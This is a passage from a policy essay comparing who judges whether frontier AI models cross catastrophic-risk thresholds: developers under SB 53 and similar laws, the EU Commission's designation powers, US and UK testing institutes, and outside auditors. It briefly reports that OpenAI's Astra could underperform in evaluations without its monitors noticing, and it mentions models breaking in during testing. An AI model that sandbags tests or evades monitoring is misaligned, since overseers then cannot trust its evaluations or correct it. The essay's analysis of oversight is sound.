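California's SB 53 turns these voluntary policies into legal duties without prescribing what they contain. Its main requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines the catastrophe (broadly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) but lets the developer decide what level of capability would make one likely. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law leaves unclear what counts as violating one's own framework.

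A company that promises less is therefore harder to catch in breach. OpenAI's documents show how this might work. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, defines "Tier 3" cyber capability in almost the same words that the older *Preparedness Framework* uses for Critical cyber capability. But it replaces the rule to halt development with commitments to apply "appropriate" mitigations and to withhold a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI describes the *Preparedness Framework* as covering practices that may go beyond legal requirements, so a breach of that stricter document may carry no fine. A regulator could answer that the newer text refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on deployment.

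New York's RAISE Act follows the same design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives the state more information sooner, but the developer still judges whether its model has crossed a threshold.

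The EU Code also depends on the developer's own organisation but is more specific about how that organisation should work. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An executive who owns the risk of a release would then have colleagues whose job is to check how it is managed, although they may all be paid by the same company.

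### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment when such a model is deployed internally on a large scale. The group argued that OpenAI had deployed the model without them.

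OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires those safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long harmful operation without human direction. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

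The framework's text partly supports both sides. In its main table, the description of the risk includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the adjoining list of safeguards calls for protection against misalignment without that condition, which favours the Midas Project. However, the list consists of "guidelines", and a second table mentions a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy, which favours OpenAI. Even in that table, the only stated condition is that the model has High or Critical capability in some area.

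OpenAI also applied two different rules to uncertainty in the same release. For hacking, it treated the model as High because it could not rule the capability out. For autonomy, it relied on the model's failure to demonstrate the capability, although under its own framework any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do. An outside judge could fairly have asked why OpenAI applied the cautious rule to hacking but not to autonomy. Under SB 53, only the attorney general's office can raise that question in court, and the penalty it can seek is small compared with the value of a major product.

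*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of SB 53's first year written with a group led by Scott Singer, makes the best case for accepting such disputes while lawmakers learn what works. It presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The state lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Illinois and New York have adopted similar laws.

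According to the review, California has yet to build much of the verification it needs. The state needs more evaluators and assessors, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. It must also decide which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The level of detail matters more for self-judgement, because the attorney general can do little to enforce a vague framework. The review discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, two of the companies concerned.

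### Knowledge, speed and commercial pressure

A developer has more access to its model than anyone else, and it can act on a test result at once. OpenAI went from preliminary test results on Astra to a public finding and new restrictions within days, which is less time than outside evaluators often get to run their tests. A developer that finds a problem can also change the training run, while a regulator could only order the developer to do so.

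Those advantages are worth less if the model can hide its capabilities during testing. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra generally respects safety restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a developer with full access to a model may still not know everything the model can do, and there is no independent check on the developer's confidence.

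Commercial pressure affects the thresholds as well as the findings. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions would prevent a simple race to the bottom, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Anthropic's 2026 change likewise makes a pause depend on its position relative to competitors. Companies have reason to include such clauses, because a careful company that stops alone may lose the market to a careless one. But the clauses also let the effective standard fall without any new evidence that the models have become safer.

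Companies can also change which dangers they look for. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. Readers could weigh those reasons because OpenAI published a change log. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification.

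A subtler problem is that choices about testing can look like technical details. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) describes how OpenAI scored Astra's refusals in capability tests. When the model declined a dangerous task, OpenAI counted this as a success, assuming the model could have done it. That choice is defensible and favours false alarms over misses, but a company that counted refusals as failures would report a much less capable model from the same answers. Martino Lena proposes that the EU keep a public list of the steps where developers make such value judgements and require them to disclose each choice.

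Developers also control what outsiders can check. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, then committed days later to embedding outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI published perplexity figures for its models to support the industry-wide limits it proposed, but according to InfoCom the figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Newman and colleagues argue that food and drug regulation long ago stopped letting manufacturers be the sole judges of their products' safety, because manufacturers have a stake in those products.

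The most systematic evidence on company policies comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, its researchers graded twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

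| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice among its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which requires no scientific breakthrough. The median company scored 0% for having an executive dedicated to risk, while Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as large as pausing development.

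These grades measure what companies have promised in writing. A company may do more or less than it has promised, so the low scores don't show that companies judge their models badly. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement, and SaferAI built the benchmark from its own earlier proposal. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so its figures for Anthropic don't describe the company's current policy. The scores do show that an outsider would struggle to establish whether a company had kept its word, and SB 53 relies on somebody being able to do that.

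### What happened when Boeing judged its own aircraft

American aviation has long combined self-judgement with supervision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected employees of a manufacturer make safety findings on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but they apply the FAA's rules, and the FAA can choose to make any finding itself. The case for this, which resembles the case for self-judgement in AI, is that the engineers who designed an aircraft know it best and the agency could not hire enough specialists to repeat their work. Airliners became very safe while the FAA relied on this system.

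The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weaknesses of delegating certification to the manufacturer. According to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after faulty readings activated MCAS.

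In September 2020, the House transportation committee reported that Boeing had been under pressure to compete with Airbus and had withheld important information from the FAA. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure.

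Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf and assign advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information and may not interfere with these employees' work. Before the FAA delegates findings on critical design features, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Separately, the FAA took back the final inspection and sign-off of each new MAX after the crashes. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume part of that work on alternate weeks.

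AI regulators could not simply copy these rules, because they lack the decades of accident data and engineering standards that aviation regulators had. But the present arrangement for AI compares poorly with aviation's. Boeing's employees applied standards that the FAA had written, while the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group apply thresholds that their own company wrote, and no outside body approves their appointment. California's attorney general can sue a developer for departing from its framework, but SB 53 gives no official the power to take over a finding from the company, as the FAA did after the crashes.

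## When a regulator designates the model

Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act lets officials overrule a developer's judgement about whether its model has crossed the threshold. Once the European Commission designates a model, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Other governments have taken smaller steps. South Korea lets a company ask a ministry whether its system falls in a regulated class, and American and British institutes test models but have no power to classify them.

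### How the Commission designates a model

Most models should enter the EU's systemic-risk class without a designation, because the developer notifies the Commission that training has passed the compute threshold. Article 52, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, gives the Commission two ways to act when no notification arrives. If it learns of a model with systemic risk that the developer has not reported, it may designate that model. Under paragraph 4, it may also designate a general-purpose model by applying the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Paragraph 4 matters most for capable models trained with too little compute to reach the threshold.

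Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy of the official text, lists seven criteria:

| Criterion | Why it might matter | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters (learned weights) | Larger models tend to be more capable | Developers keep getting more from smaller models |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | More and better data usually improves a model | Size is easy to count, but quality has no agreed measure |
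| (c) Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | Developers can estimate it early | It has the same gaps as the compute threshold |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | A model that handles genetic data may pose different dangers from a chatbot | A narrow biology model may not count as general-purpose, and the Act's rules for these models would then not apply |
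| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks, scalability and access to tools | It comes closest to direct evidence of capability | Results depend on how well testers elicit the model's abilities |
| (f) Reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | A fault in a widely used model spreads further | A popular model may be harmless |
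| (g) Number of registered end-users | The same reasoning applies to the public | It leaves out people who use a model without registering |

The Commission must take these criteria into account, but the Annex gives them no weights, and the Act's preamble calls only for an "overall assessment". Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, and 12,000 European businesses register to use it as an agent that writes and runs software. The compute figure gives little reason to designate the model. The number of business users creates a presumption that it has a high impact on the market, and its test scores for autonomy may rival those of the leading models. The Commission could designate the model on that basis. If the scores were mediocre, the Commission would have to decide whether reach alone was enough, which the Annex doesn't settle.

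Developers therefore get less warning from Annex XIII than from the compute threshold, because they can calculate FLOP but not the outcome of an overall assessment. A designation also means something different from a company's finding that its model is "High" or "Critical". The Commission has to find capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so it may designate a model because much of the economy depends on it. That designation would not show whether the model could coach a novice through making a weapon.

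The Commission can also amend the Annex through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. This lets the criteria keep up with new training methods without a new statute, but it also means the Commission drafts changes to the criteria it applies.

### Reassessment and the public list

A designated developer must wait six months before it can ask the Commission to reassess the model, and its request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designates a model on 1 March, the developer can apply from 1 September. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation on 1 December, the developer can apply again from 1 June the following year. The Commission must take a request into account but may decline to open a reassessment, and Article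 52 sets no deadline for its answer.

The waiting period protects a small office from repeated requests, but a developer may have to wait at least half a year to challenge a mistaken designation this way. Because the reasons must be new, a developer that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has to go to court. The provision offers reassessment to developers whose models the Commission designated under paragraph 4, but does not mention those whose models it designated for lack of notification, or those that notified it and failed to win an exception.

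Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list is meant to cover all such models, including those that entered the class through notification. Customers could use it to see which models carry the extra duties, and researchers could use it to spot missing models. Article 52(6) does not set a date for the first edition or require the Commission to give reasons for each entry.

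### Powers to get information, run tests and order measures

The Commission needs evidence to designate a model well, and the developer holds most of it. The Commission can now demand that evidence under Articles 91 to 93.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to assess whether they are complying. In each request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The standard documentation covers parameters, data, compute, and types of input and output, so it matches criteria (a) to (d) closely. But the Act exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from keeping this documentation unless the model is already in the class, so the Commission may have less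 documentation to start with for some open models.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests and can request access to the model through an API (an interface for sending it requests from software) or by other means, including source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.

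The AI Office may use this power either to check a developer's compliance when documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate the dangers of models "with systemic risk". Neither purpose fits the hardest designation cases well. A model below the compute threshold may not yet be in the systemic-risk class, and its developer may be meeting every duty it has. The Commission could treat such a case as a compliance question by saying that it suspects the developer of failing to notify it of a model with high-impact capabilities. It would struggle to say this about a model that interests it only because of its reach. The AI Office can always test a released model as an ordinary customer, but the safeguards would be on, so the tests would be a poor guide to what the model could do without them.

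Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a developer comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce risk has to follow an Article 92 evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall, though any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". If a developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by changing their behaviour without a finding that they broke the rules.

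Fines back all three powers. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, including for ignoring an information request or obstructing a test. Christoph, writing before the powers began, put the maximum for those two offences at 1%, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% maximum to them too.

### The first information requests

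The Commission used Article 91 for the first time in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers under the Act, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but at least some requests were sent earlier, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used the power that week. Borak (2026) also reported the requests that day, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places that post on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

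Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. According to Borak, the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

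The Commission did not name any of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, so a request is not in itself a sign of suspicion.

Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and thinks they were less simple than this suggests. The title could mislead a recipient because, as Mondaq explains, companies need not answer a simple request under the Act's separate regime for AI systems, whereas Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to supply what the Commission asks for. Even so, Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer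 that one either.

Little is publicly known about the replies. A Commission spokesman told AFP that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins during testing that summer, but he gave no details of the discussions. The safety questions that Virkkunen described all concern the precautions around powerful models, not whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Commission can examine those precautions without settling how powerful each model is. AFP, Euractiv and Mondaq mention no designation in their accounts. A forced designation would have been bigger news than a questionnaire, so its absence from their coverage is some evidence, though not strong, that the Commission had not made one by then.

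### What the AI Office can check for itself

A developer's answers are useful only if someone at the AI Office can judge how good they are. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, an MEP asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in reply that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

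Forty people is a reasonable number for reading reports but a small team for repeating tests. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that the EU's recent amendments to the Act gave the office more work, including exclusive supervision of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The office must also recruit from a small pool of candidates. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power.

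The Commission has tried to make up the difference by hiring outside specialists. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, it awarded contracts to METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp, an American company that stress-tests AI models. The contracts concern "loss of control", in which a model escapes human oversight, and include work on tools to help officials judge how the risk from powerful models is changing. The Commission has also put out a tender that includes evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

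The Commission can bring in experts faster by contract than by recruitment, and it can end the contracts. But these specialists also work with the companies that the Commission supervises. Hatheway notes that METR gets early access to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and computing credits from AI laboratories. An adviser with these benefits has something to lose if a laboratory takes offence, though that does not make its advice biased, and an evaluator without such access would know much less. The Commission could reduce this dependence by obtaining access itself under Article 92 and appointing the experts to use it.

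Information can also reach the office without passing through the developer. Employees can report violations through a whistleblower tool, and they may know how hard the company's testers tried, which is difficult to learn from the company's own reports. Businesses that build on a general-purpose model have a right to complain about its developer, and they may notice that the model can do something its documentation leaves out.

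### Asking the ministry first

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy and hiring. A company must first assess for itself whether its system is high-impact. If it is unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm, and the ministry can consult experts before answering.

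This procedure suits a company that wants certainty before it invests in compliance or signs contracts. It does less to identify companies that would rather remain in doubt, because asking is voluntary. The class depends mainly on what people use a system for, which a ministry can often judge from a description of the product. The same procedure would be harder to apply to a capability trigger, because the ministry would have to judge the model on evidence the applicant had selected, and its answer might be out of date after the next round of training. Korea uses a compute threshold to impose separate safety duties on the largest models, so its ministry has not had to make that kind of judgement under the confirmation procedure.

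### Testing without the power to decide

The American and British governments have offices that test AI models, but neither has an equivalent of designation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. It focuses mainly on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI was the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration reorganised it, and it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway argues that its tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence.

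The UK's AI Security Institute is also a government body that tests models with their developers' consent. It can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it has no legal power to demand a model, classify it or delay its release. Companies may share more with a tester that cannot punish them, and neither institute needs to defend its results in court before it warns a developer. But a company can refuse early access, and the British institute had none to Mythos 5.1. A developer that agrees to testing can also reject the tester's conclusion, because only the developer's own finding counts under its safety policy.

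The White House considered going further, according to a New York Times report of 4 May 2026 that Hatheway describes. The administration was weighing an executive order to set up a working group of technology executives and officials, which would develop ways for the government to vet new models before release. One option would have put the National Security Agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the director of national intelligence in charge of the reviews. An adverse review would not necessarily have stopped a release. Hatheway objects that a review without consequences is not oversight, and that the companies under review should not help to design it.

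Such a working group could give agencies an early look at a model, but it could not create a regulated class without a statute. The same limit applies to the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump named Jay Clayton to lead in October 2026. Congress had not passed a general law on frontier models by the end of November, so the federal government had no counterpart to Article 52(4).

### The FRONTIER Act

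The bill that comes closest to having a regulator designate models is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and assess safety continually. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

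In making that finding, the Secretary would decide whether a particular activity is dangerous enough to stop, whereas the Commission's designation decides which models carry continuing duties. The Commission can designate a model long before anyone suspects an accident, while the Secretary's order would come later and burden the developer far more. The American power would also extend to development and internal use, where the EU Act's coverage is doubtful. It could therefore have covered the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, if the Secretary had known of the danger in time.

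The bill's effect on state law is in dispute. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the version Obernolte and Trahan introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. The revised text had not appeared a week later.

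*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, which helps her. But any bill still needs a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

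If federal law set a floor, California could respond to the weaknesses of self-judgement by amending SB 53 to let state officials make findings about models. A federal ceiling would prevent states from doing this, at least in the areas the bill reserves.

### Legal force, slowness and political pressure

The case for letting a regulator decide is strongest when a developer has an incentive to answer dishonestly. The Commission sells no models and applies the same criteria to every company, and a developer cannot rewrite those criteria when a rival releases something dangerous. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose in the EU now, the Commission could demand the proxy tests behind the company's claim, have its own experts repeat them, and fine the company for withholding evidence. California's attorney general would have to sue to test the same claim.

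However, the Commission could not match the speed of OpenAI's first finding on Astra. To order a safeguard based on its own evidence, it would have to consult the Board, request access, wait for the developer to provide it, run the evaluation and then make its case. Its record with online platforms suggests this could take a long time. Christoph says the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but its early cases produced no fines in their first year. He still thinks the cases had an effect, because platforms began to take compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

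A slow process does less harm in designation than it would in an emergency order, because a model stays on the market when the Commission puts it in the class. A mistaken designation only means extra paperwork and testing for the developer. The Commission can therefore reasonably designate on incomplete evidence, without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous, provided that it does so early enough for the duties to make a difference.

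Political pressure is harder to prevent by design. The Commission is a political body, and most of the leading developers are American, so a designation could easily turn into a trade dispute. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet. Lau and colleagues describe a recent controversy in the Commerce Department, whose agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, for suspected smuggling. According to the New York Times, the department passed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers made contact. A spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure. The episode concerns chip exports and does not show that the department gave in to pressure, but a developer with billions of dollars at stake could plausibly contact it about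 a model.

Publishing reasons is the usual protection against inconsistent decisions, because it lets outsiders see when a regulator treats similar models differently. However, the European Commission prefers to hold private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which it calls a "first tool of choice", and keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. Private talks are quicker than formal procedures, and engineers may speak more openly in them. But outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office examined a model and found it harmless, accepted a weak answer or never asked. If the Commission published a few sentences of reasons for each entry on its public list, and for each decision not to designate a prominent model, outsiders could check its judgement without seeing trade secrets.

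## When an outside evaluator or accredited certifier judges

The European Commission can appoint outside experts to test a model, but most outsiders who examine frontier models today do so by agreement with the developer. Outside evaluators don't sell the model, so they have less reason than the developer to play down a dangerous result. The questions they can settle depend on whether they are testing, auditing or certifying.

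### Testing, auditing and certifying

An evaluator tests the model. For the weapons threshold, a specialist group might put several hundred laboratory questions to a model and report that it answered 80% correctly. An auditor checks the company, for instance whether staff tested the version that customers use and whether executives followed the company's policy. If that policy treats a score of 75% on the laboratory questions as an alert, an auditor could find that the company failed to act when it should have. A certifier compares a product or an organisation with a set standard and issues a certificate. The outsider's finding would bind the developer only if a law gave the certificate force, for example by banning the sale of products without one.

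An accreditation body examines whether a laboratory, auditor or certifier has the skill, procedures and independence for a particular kind of work, and it can withdraw its approval. Most countries use the same family of international standards. Testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, bodies that certify products follow ISO/IEC 17065, and accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011 and review one another. In the EU, each member state appoints a single national accreditation body.

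Accreditation covers only a stated scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water is not accredited to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen. Accreditation also requires a standard for the work, and there isn't one yet for frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* found no accepted set of audit criteria detailed enough to use, and nobody has settled how hard a tester must try to elicit a capability before reporting that a model lacks it.

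Of the three jobs, only testing is routine. Auditing is at an early stage. According to the same paper, METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk is among the first assessments to reach even the paper's lowest level of assurance. Nobody yet certifies that a frontier model is above or below a capability threshold. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and a company could meet it whether or not its model had crossed the weapons threshold. The EU AI Act gives accredited private certifiers a role for some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric tools, but not for general-purpose models.

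### Laws and pledges that bring in outsiders

Illinois comes closest to making outside evaluation compulsory, because its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required outside evaluations, which was true in practice because the Illinois duty had not begun. A yearly audit requirement also does not require testing each new model, so a developer could release a model in February and replace it in October, before the auditor next reports. Developers must give the auditor access, but that duty alone does not give the auditor power to classify a model or delay its release.

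California has started by regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit, despite the headline of a CBS News report, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told CBS News that the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework".

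California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit in the state without registering. Covered audits examine the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so an audit of whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework appears to qualify. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the matter under review. In each report, the auditor must state whether the company kept to its internal safety standards. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

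Legislators softened one of these protections before the law was enacted. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can apply to a frontier laboratory the day after finishing its report. The law also has the auditor give its report to the audited company and keep a copy for ten years, so the state may have to request the report to learn of an adverse finding.

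SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above the register. A state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and it may suspend or end a designation for conflicts of interest, misstatements or poor work. This resembles accreditation, with the state as the accreditation body, but the standards have yet to be written. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency must develop the criteria for judging them. An executive order of 18 September moved the agency's deadline from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register under the same order, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

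A designated organisation's finding does not bind the developer. If somebody sues over harm from a model, that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq interprets this as a possible mitigating factor for the developer. The clause mentions that the audit was performed under a recognised standard but does not mention its result, so a developer might claim some credit for an audit that found serious problems, although a court would presumably want to read the report before giving any.

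California may go further. The executive order called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside frontier laboratories and having them check companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models alongside their own staff, which is a stronger commitment than the recommendation NPR describes. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if a genuine search finds nobody qualified. However, the evaluators' results go into a risk assessment that the signatory completes. An outside expert whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 is less independent of the regulator but has more influence on the outcome, because the Commission can order measures based on the expert's tests.

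The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. NPR reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices, so a company can choose either an audit or an evaluation. The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and an outsider's finding under it binds nobody. AP lists continuous independent evaluation of frontier models among the leading proposals in Congress, but lawmakers had not agreed which ideas to include in a final bill.

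Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September, and OpenAI signed up its four assessors in November. Embedded evaluators can watch a test as it happens and ask the people who ran it what they left out, which would help with the elicitation problem. The pledges do not change who decides under either company's policy. An embedded evaluator who thinks a model has crossed a threshold can advise the executives, but they may disagree. A draft bill from Anthropic would also have evaluators report imminent risks.

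People who favour outside scrutiny disagree about whether the law should compel it. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio, in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), that companies may test models as a performance to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that organisations that commission an assessment only to comply with a law tend to do the minimum, and that their assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Both effects are plausible. A vague duty to obtain an audit would invite the minimum, but a law that specified the access, time and publication required would make a token audit harder.

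### Access, time and publication

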